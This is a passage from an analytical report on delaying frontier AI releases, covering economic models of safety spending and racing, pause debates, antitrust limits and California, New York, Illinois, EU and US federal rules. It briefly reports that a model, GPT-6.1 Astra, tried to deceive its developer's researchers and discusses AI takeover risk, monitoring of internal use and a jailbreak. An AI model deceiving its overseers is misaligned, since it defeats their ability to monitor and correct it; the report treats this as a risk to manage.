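These numbers are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide ranges, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so its effect could be smaller. Lifland's results and Gould and Bostock's come from the same model, so any mistake in it would affect both. The ranking is more believable than the exact figures, because a deep cut in research computing affects every experiment, while a delay to one run affects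 only that run.

A 126-day delay is about a third of the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 15% cap would reach only the lower end of his range of one to two years. Larsen and Dean think that would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a longer-lasting policy.

But the value of a delay also depends on how people use the time. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If some of those issues would have let someone steal the next model, the delay was useful even if it did little to postpone superintelligence. A 60-day wait would also give testers 60 days with each model before it could influence the next one.

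### Gan's model of safety spending

Besides slowing AI down, a company can reduce the danger from internal use by doing more safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the computing power for it should come from customers or from capability research.

In Gan's main scenario, a company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, computing power doubles every six months, and 18 months of full-speed development bring a 75% chance of losing control of AI. The danger in any month is

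(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a given ability for a month, *k* is the danger of making it more capable, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. More knowledge reduces both dangers by the same proportion. If progress is slower, the company has more time to learn but is also exposed to *h* for more months at each level of ability.

Safety research has diminishing returns in this model. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, since staff can learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety. Raising that share from 5% to about 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. The company then halves the danger every six months instead of every eight.

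Gan then lets the company cut customers' service over the 18 months by 11.5%, or about two months of average service. Spread evenly, the cut would raise safety's share of computing to about 15% and lower customers' share to 35%. Using more of the safety computing early is better, because what the company learns then reduces danger for longer. With this timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

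The company gets this result without delaying anything. Capability research still gets its 50%, and each new level of ability arrives on its original date. If the company could also cut capability research, the 51% would fall by less than one percentage point under the same limit on lost service.

The reduction follows largely from Gan's assumption about safety research. He sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. If safety research were less productive, the 51% would be too low. He also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, and he calls his numbers a conditional scenario, not estimates.

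Whether the computing power for safety work should come from customers depends on how much they could use once the 18 months are over. If they could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing power, delaying that moment would be a large loss to them, so they lose less by giving up computing power now. If they could use less, capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if capability research uses more than 64% of computing power to begin with. Gan notes that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking the computing power from capability research, as Larsen and Dean propose, would lead to a smaller loss.

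In Gan's model, a cap also has to be strict to gain much time. Halving the share for capability research slows progress by only about 29% at first, and growing computing power makes up for some of that loss, so the 18 months become about 22.

### Matching the delay to the danger

| Danger | Does delaying release help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | Yes, if the developer improves safeguards or defenders use the time | Blocking only the dangerous uses |
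| Rivals use the model to speed up their research | Yes | Blocks on AI research and copying |
| Thieves take the weights | Very little | Better security before training, or a later start |
| The model acts against its developer during internal use | No | Limits on internal use, and monitoring |
| Each model speeds up work on the next | Not inside the company | Waiting periods or caps on research computing |
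| A company gains too much power over everyone else | No, it can make this worse | Slower development and wider access to existing models |

Some dangers call for limits even before a model is used internally. Westover points out that thieves could steal a company's research methods and misuse them even if the company never built a dangerous model. A waiting period before release wouldn't prevent that, and neither would delaying one training run, unless the company used the extra time to improve security.

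Developers should delay a release when outsiders could misuse the model and more time would improve the safeguards or defences. When the model misbehaves towards its developer, they need to restrict internal use too. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Cancelling its release protected customers, but protecting the researchers would also require OpenAI to limit what the model did inside the company.

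## Does one developer's delay help if its rivals carry on?

Holding back a model lowers the risk only if rivals don't create the same risk themselves. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next day, nearly all of the avoided risk returns (*s* in the test for waiting is close to 1). If the rival slows down too, the delay can prevent more harm than the first developer could have caused by itself.

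### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B each have a finished model and can release it now or spend three months on safety work first. If they release at the same time, each earns $10 billion. If only one waits, the early company earns $16 billion and the late one $4 billion. Each early release also causes $12 billion of expected harm, of which $2 billion falls on A, $2 billion on B and $8 billion on everyone else.

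The table shows A's result in billions of dollars. The last column changes one assumption by treating the danger as a catastrophe that can happen only once, so an early release by either company or both costs each of them $20 billion.

| What the companies do | Harm adds up | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 | 10 |
| A releases, B waits | 14 | −4 |
| A waits, B releases | 2 | −16 |
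| Both release | 6 | −10 |

When the harms from each release add up, A does better by releasing whether or not B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore release and get 6, although both would have got 10 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait would help little, because each company gains by breaking it. Liability would help more, because both companies would wait without any agreement if each had to pay the full $12 billion of harm from its own release.

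If the risk is a single catastrophe that would hit both companies, A wants to do whatever B does, and it should wait if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that B will wait. Trust matters much more in this case, and a believable signal from one company could be enough to get both to wait. So people who expect ordinary accidents and people who fear extinction can disagree about whether a voluntary pause would spread, even if they agree about how selfish companies are.

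### How long a company waits when a rival is close

Companies choose a date as well as whether to wait. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that start work at the same time. Their models improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and profits are worth less the later they arrive. The first to release gets a share α (alpha) of the market, which is more than half. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

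*e*^(−*rt*) × *q*(*t*) × its market share

where *r* is the rate at which later profits lose value and *q* is the model's quality. In Qi's worked example, *q*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−γ*t*), where γ is the speed of improvement, and the harm from a release is (1 − *q*)². A firm with no rival would release at

*t*_M = (1/γ) ln((γ + *r*)/*r*)

When a firm has a rival, the first release comes at the earliest date when a firm does as well by releasing first as by letting the other release first and following at *t*_M.

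Suppose that the gap between a model and its best possible version halves every two months, and that profits lose about 3.4% of their value with each month of delay. Qi's formulas then give these dates:

| First firm's market share | First release | Harm, compared with release on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no advantage) | 6.9 months | 1% |
| 55% | 3.0 months | 12% |
| 60% | 2.1 months | 24% |
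| 70% | 1.1 months | 46% |
| 80% | 0.6 months | 67% |

Even a small advantage from going first cuts the wait by more than half. The best wait for society would be 7.6 months if releasing on day one did harm equal to the value of a perfected model, and about 12 months if it did 100 times as much. With the smaller harm, a firm without a rival would wait almost that long, so competition causes most of the shortfall.

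In this model, a firm with a lead waits longer. If the rival couldn't release anything for three months, a firm that expected a 70% share would wait almost three months instead of 1.1. If the rival couldn't release for a year, the firm would wait only 6.9 months, because after that more safety work would no longer make the product more valuable and further delay would lower profits.

Qi's model is a good explanation of why companies hurry, but a poor guide to how many months they should wait. It has both firms release on the early date, but by the paper's own payoffs, a firm that expected its rival to release then would earn more by releasing later. More seriously, Qi assumes that further development always makes an AI model safer. Development also makes frontier models more capable, which can make their faults more dangerous, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. In addition, nobody has measured α for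 AI.

Qi also finds that a minimum safety standard works better than a fixed delay. If developers have to freeze a model when they announce it and then wait a month, they announce it a month earlier. With a 70% share, they would freeze it after about three days of work. This result depends on the freeze, so it counts less against rules that let developers keep improving a model during the wait.

### The most optimistic developer decides

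Developers can release a dangerous model without being greedy or racing each other. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of people who all want to do good and can each take an action alone. If they judge the action's value separately, the person who overestimates it most will probably act, even if everyone else thinks acting is a mistake.

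Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to build one has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is 58% with five developers, 83% with ten and 97% with 20. To bring the chance down to 16% with five developers, each would have to demand enough evidence to reduce its own chance of error to about 3.4%.

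Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgement of the others who could have acted. If four companies have held back similar models, the fifth should suspect that its favourable test results are wrong. But it can do that only if it knows what the others have held back and why, and companies often keep this information to themselves.

The percentages are probably too high for frontier AI, because developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors are not independent. But five companies that rely on the same faulty test will all be wrong together. The curse is most serious for open weights, because the optimistic developer can't reverse the release.

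### Rules that relax when a rival releases first

Some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a similar change if it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

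In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment, quoted by Qi, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. The revised policy still promises a delay when Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

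This matches the behaviour of the leader in Qi's model, which waits only while its lead lasts. But the company itself decides whether it is ahead. When two companies are nearly level, each can honestly conclude that it isn't the leader, and then neither waits.

All of these rules rely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other models and tools already make possible. This is often the right measure. If a criminal can get the same help from an older model, withholding the new one protects nobody. Anthropic made a reasonable argument like this about the Fable 5 jailbreak. However, even if such a rule is applied correctly to each release, the total risk can still grow far too high.

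Suppose two companies' models give attackers the same dangerous ability, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year as long as either model is available. If only one company withdraws its model, the risk stays the same. Withdrawing both would remove the risk, even though each company can truthfully say that its own model adds none. In practice, the second model usually does add some risk, because it gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break. If each set has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 10% with one model to 19% with two.

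Small additions to risk also build up. Suppose a company may release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. It could follow this rule for 24 releases, each adding the full 10%, and still raise the risk almost tenfold, for example from 1 in 10,000 per year to about 1 in 1,000.

A fixed baseline prevents this, and OpenAI uses one when it compares a model's biological help with the tools of 2021. But its clause about rivals lets the baseline move again when the company chooses safeguards. Requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's is a weak limit if the rival has almost none. A better rule would cap the total risk from all models, but no company can do that alone, because someone would have to divide the permitted risk among competitors.

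### Stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander started a long argument about these questions in late 2026 with his post "Against SURA" (short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which a company worried about AI must stop even if it expects the race to continue, its employees should quit whatever their role, and a worried country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

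Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of people who confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. One character keeps proposing that the United States and China stop together, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead while America stopped.

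Alexander thinks a global pause, which he calls Plan A, will probably fail. He thinks much of humanity's chance of survival then depends on Plan C, in which careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safer before they release it. He worries that if those companies have already stopped and their concerned staff have left, the least careful companies will be in front.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the economic version of this argument. Monitoring and delays cost money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. He argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. A lead is also valuable in Qi's model, but it isn't enough, because a company that can afford to wait may still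 decide to sell.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C is hard to distinguish from ordinary racing. Whether a company wants to dominate the market or gain time for safety, it would build powerful AI as fast as it could and believe itself to be the good one. Rivals can't see its motive, so they have the same reason to hurry in either case.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander has argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving defends a limited or conditional one. In such a pause, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It moves staff to alignment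 or to improving products, so it keeps its people and its income. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

This is a good reply to Alexander's main objection. A company that pauses for two months and then resumes loses some of its lead, but it doesn't leave the race to the least careful developers. In the payoff table with one shared catastrophe, trying a pause could be worthwhile even if the rival probably wouldn't follow. When harm adds up, a rival would take the pausing company's customers, and a pause by one company would need other support, such as liability or a law.

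Irving also disputes that companies would agree more easily to a conditional pause than to an outright one. Conditions require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions, which they seldom do. His own plan has the same problem, because a company has to decide whether its rivals have followed closely enough, and it will be under pressure to decide that they haven't. A fixed date for reviewing the pause, with outside evaluators to confirm what each company has stopped, would make that decision harder to distort.

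Mowshowitz accepts that extreme forms of SURA could hurt the chances of Plan C but thinks reasonable ones would probably help both plans. He also thinks it looks wrong in principle to help build something that might kill everyone. For people who hold that view firmly, saying that someone else would build it anyway is no excuse, just as it wouldn't excuse other serious wrongdoing. A payoff table can't settle that part of the dispute, but it can show that a company that stops for moral reasons hasn't necessarily made the world safer.

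### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a leading company can make its rivals more careful by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

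Safety frameworks are some evidence that one developer's example can lead others to follow. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months, and by December 2025 METR could compare the frameworks of 12 companies. Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason, since governments had also obtained promises from many of these companies at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Many of the frameworks were also weak, with a median score of only 18% in the study by Stelling and colleagues.

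The February revision is evidence in the other direction, since Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because rivals were continuing. A job candidate may prefer the company with better monitoring, and a rival can copy that monitoring at moderate cost, but copying a long delay means giving up sales and perhaps the lead. The race to the top is therefore more likely to spread cheap, visible practices than long delays.

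Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the first race doesn't justify the second. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place. That weakens the case for staying in front to influence others, although a lead would still let Anthropic wait longer.

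### The lead over China

American companies could agree among themselves to delay and still face competition from China. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he also wants to slow down, and he thinks one or two extra years of alignment work could help greatly. He puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months, so even one extra year would use it up unless China slowed down too or the lead grew.

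The plan in his September essay included both coordinating with China on AI safety and keeping export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to hold China back and has room to take reasonable precautions. Export controls could lengthen the lead, though they might also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate. So far the cooperation is modest. Amodei mentions a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't slow anyone's research.

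The AI Futures Project thinks the required delay is much longer than the American lead, so Lifland concludes that such a delay would probably require an international agreement. The group doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI's help. It wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the group thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

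This is similar to Irving's conditional pause, but with countries instead of companies, and it has the same difficulty. American officials would have to judge whether China had really stopped, and training runs are easier to hide than to find. The plan does address the objection that a pause would let China take the lead, because the pause has an end point. How much of its lead the United States would lose would depend on how long the talks lasted.

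The China argument is also much stronger against a long halt in development than against a delayed release. A company that keeps a finished model from the public for two months still has the model, and so does its country. If the company keeps its weights secure, the delay may even help, because Chinese developers can't train models on the answers of one they can't use.

### What the September promises require

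In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing AI development, but his call committed only Anthropic, and only to hosting embedded evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together, but that, like coordination with China, requires governments to act.

Later that month, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's new official name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

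- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and in use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord refers only vaguely to future laws and that Amodei told reporters it was "a start".

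The four layers could make it easier to find out that a model is dangerous, but they don't set a level of risk at which a company must hold it back, and they include no plan for what a company should do when a rival goes ahead. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. It also quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That principle is sensible for ordinary products, but it doesn't solve the problem in the payoff table, because one company's care doesn't protect it, or anyone else, from a rival's early release.

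Outside auditors could still help indirectly. Qi finds that voluntary promises can hold when rivals can see whether a company is keeping them. If auditors published the dates on which training stopped and restarted, a company could wait with less fear that a rival was secretly breaking its promise. The accord's reports go to each company's own board, so the auditors would need permission to tell competitors.

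### What competition law allows

An agreement between rivals to delay their products can be illegal even if their motives are good. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to delay a model is safe under that rule because there is no agreement, even if it considers what its rivals have announced. If two leading companies privately agreed to hold back their next models until March, they would risk a lawsuit from the government or customers. Individuals can face criminal charges for the clearest violations.

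A safety motive does not necessarily protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls. Unlike a safety pause, that agreement delayed a technology that would have reduced harm, but the case shows that an agreement to delay a technology can itself be the offence.

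Without going that far, companies can usually share safety research, report vulnerabilities to each other, develop common tests and jointly ask Congress for a law. Common standards are legally safer when they are open, concern safety and let each company set its own prices and launch dates. So companies meeting under the White House accord can probably develop a shared test for dangerous cyber abilities, but a shared release calendar would be much riskier. The president's support would not protect them, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval by officials gives no immunity.

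European Union competition law exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. A short joint delay to fix a serious danger might qualify. The companies would have to judge for themselves whether it did and defend that judgment later, with billions of dollars at stake.

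So the law makes Alexander's second choice, a pause agreed among the most careful companies, riskier than Irving's pause by one company that hopes others will follow. Even under Irving's version, the company would need to word its announcement carefully, because US regulators have treated a public invitation to collude as unlawful even if no one accepts it. Congress could remove the problem by exempting narrow safety agreements or by requiring every frontier developer to meet the same standard before release. A common standard would also keep careful companies from losing customers to rivals that skipped the safety work.

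## What does the law ask of large and small developers?

No American law sets a level of safety that a frontier model must reach before release. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. They reserve the heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risk, and its rules depend on the model rather than the company's revenue. The US government has no statute for reviewing frontier models, but its export controls took two of them off the market in June 2026.

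### California's two classes of developer

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", whatever the company's size. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, giving a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions;
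- report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models;
- let safety staff report serious dangers without punishment.

None of these duties involves testing the model. A small developer could publish a one-page transparency report that doesn't mention any danger. The statute requires summaries of risk assessments only from large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them as part of every developer's report.

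A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. It must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The $500 million threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a start-up that a technology giant controls doesn't count as small. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing escapes the heavier duties, because money from investors isn't included. A start-up whose revenue jumped from $40 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027 would take on those duties only in 2028.

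SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but can't be fined under it. Employees can still sue over retaliation, and ordinary negligence law still applies.

A large developer can be penalized for releasing a model when its own framework required it to wait. However, the developer decides what the framework requires, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty could be $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the damage to its reputation probably matters more.

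Under the reporting rules, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it leads to death or injury, by which time the thief may have had the model for months.

A model's deception of its developer can also count as a reportable incident, but only if the model was trying to get around controls or monitoring, it was not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is hard to tell from public accounts whether GPT-6.1 Astra's attempts to deceive OpenAI's researchers met those conditions. California keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

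### New York and Illinois

New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026.

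The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no such ban and copies most of SB 53. New York therefore dropped a legal limit on risk before it took effect. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Again, only large frontier developers face these fines.

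New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but it doesn't have to cover the model's safety. A company that doesn't file one faces a further penalty of $1,000 a day.

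Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so few large developers could avoid all of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds and nearly the same duties as New York's law, but it also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

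Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first American law to require such audits, and warns that qualified auditors will be scarce. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Auditors will mainly check whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. They could therefore catch a company that skipped a promised biological test, but could not stop a release on the grounds that the promised test was too easy.

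### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can classify dangerous models below the threshold as posing systemic risk too.

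The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers of less powerful models are excused from some paperwork if they publish the weights, but this exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

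A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter set out in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and agree not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. This agreement is closer to a legal duty to delay than anything in the state laws, although each company proposes its own limit. Signatories also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally before release, and to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

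OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses still has duties under the AI Act and must find another way to show that it meets them.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need its permission to release a model. The AI Act mainly covers models put on the European market, so it protects less against the dangers of a model that stays inside a laboratory.

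| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same | More than 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk duties |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same | None |
| Duties by the time of release | Basic report from all; framework and risk summaries from large developers | Same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Same as New York | Notification, testing, risk reduction and security |
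| Relief for small firms | No framework and no fines under the act | Same | Same, and no audit | Simpler ways to follow the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to block a release | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

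### Three invented developers

Suppose a large laboratory has $20 billion in revenue and sells access to a closed model trained with 10^27 FLOP. A start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. A second start-up, the adapter, downloads those weights and retrains the model for its own purposes with 10^22 FLOP, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars in chip rental.

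| | Large laboratory | Open-weight start-up | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developer, with all duties | Frontier developer, with basic duties and no fines under the act | Not a frontier developer |
| New York | Same, plus the disclosure statement and fee | Same | Same |
| Illinois | Same as New York, plus the audit | Same | Probably not a frontier developer |
| EU | Provider of a systemic-risk model, with all duties | Same as the large laboratory | No duties as the model's provider |

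The open-weight start-up's duties differ most between California and the EU. In California, it can publish the one-page report and the weights on the same day, even if it has never tested whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The EU requires it to test the model and reduce any systemic risk. The maximum EU fine of €15 million would be more than a third of the start-up's yearly revenue, while the laboratory's maximum of $600 million would be 3% of its yearly revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so the start-up would be unlikely to face the full amount.

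The start-up could try to avoid the European rules with a licence that excludes the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that built the model into a product for the European market would then count as the model's provider. A small company using a free model might not expect this.

The state laws count the compute used in the original training run as well as in later changes, so the adapter's model is still a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train one. The adapter used a tiny fraction of that, so they don't meet the definition. Illinois leaves out this requirement about the person's own compute, so a strict regulator might count the adapter as a frontier developer. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and the adapter would owe only the basic duties anyway.

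Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For this model, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, thousands of times what the adapter used.

The adapter could therefore remove the model's safeguards and publish the result, and none of these laws would require it to test for catastrophic risk first. The start-up that released the original can't stop the adapter. The last good opportunity to prevent this harm is before the start-up releases the weights, when the state laws require it to do very little.

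California may still change which developers SB 53 covers. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in putting the law into practice.

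### Federal review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that he had postponed a signing in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners. The order says that the section containing this invitation doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*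 therefore describes the review as voluntary oversight short of licensing.

Officials finished the detailed guidelines at the start of August and showed them to selected companies without publishing them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relying on people briefed at the White House, reports that the guidelines cover closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but don't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it.

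Those limits could reduce some risks of internal use, but officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. By then, staff may already have been using a model for months.

Open-weight models are exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models from American companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Fortune, 2026) points out that the guidelines also seem to leave out Chinese open models, which worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would have little influence on Chinese developers anyway.

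The exemption makes commercial sense because it puts fewer obstacles in front of American companies that are trying to catch up. As a safety rule, it is backwards, because open models need a check before release more than closed ones do. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model after release, but it cannot recall an open one. Officials may have noticed this problem, since Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that they were considering extending the review to open models.

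The review would clearly cover only one of the three invented developers, the large laboratory. Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it. Smaller companies can't easily check whether it covers them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the guidelines, after officials had left most smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The guidelines were still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

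### GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable

"De facto" fairly describes how the government treated two developers that summer. OpenAI restricted the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, before the August guidelines existed. A request is close to an order when a company depends on the government's goodwill, and industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping even the voluntary review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

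The government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 only ten days after Trump signed the order. American export law can require a company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to sensitive technology, even inside the United States. A company that sells a model to anyone online can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why the export controls led to a complete suspension.

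The suspension lasted 19 days and got Anthropic to fix a specific fault quickly. It came without evidence of catastrophe, which critics sometimes assume a regulator would wait for. But the public never saw a standard that Fable had failed or a test it had to pass before returning, and outsiders could not tell whether the suspension had prevented any harm.

### How often models reach Europe late

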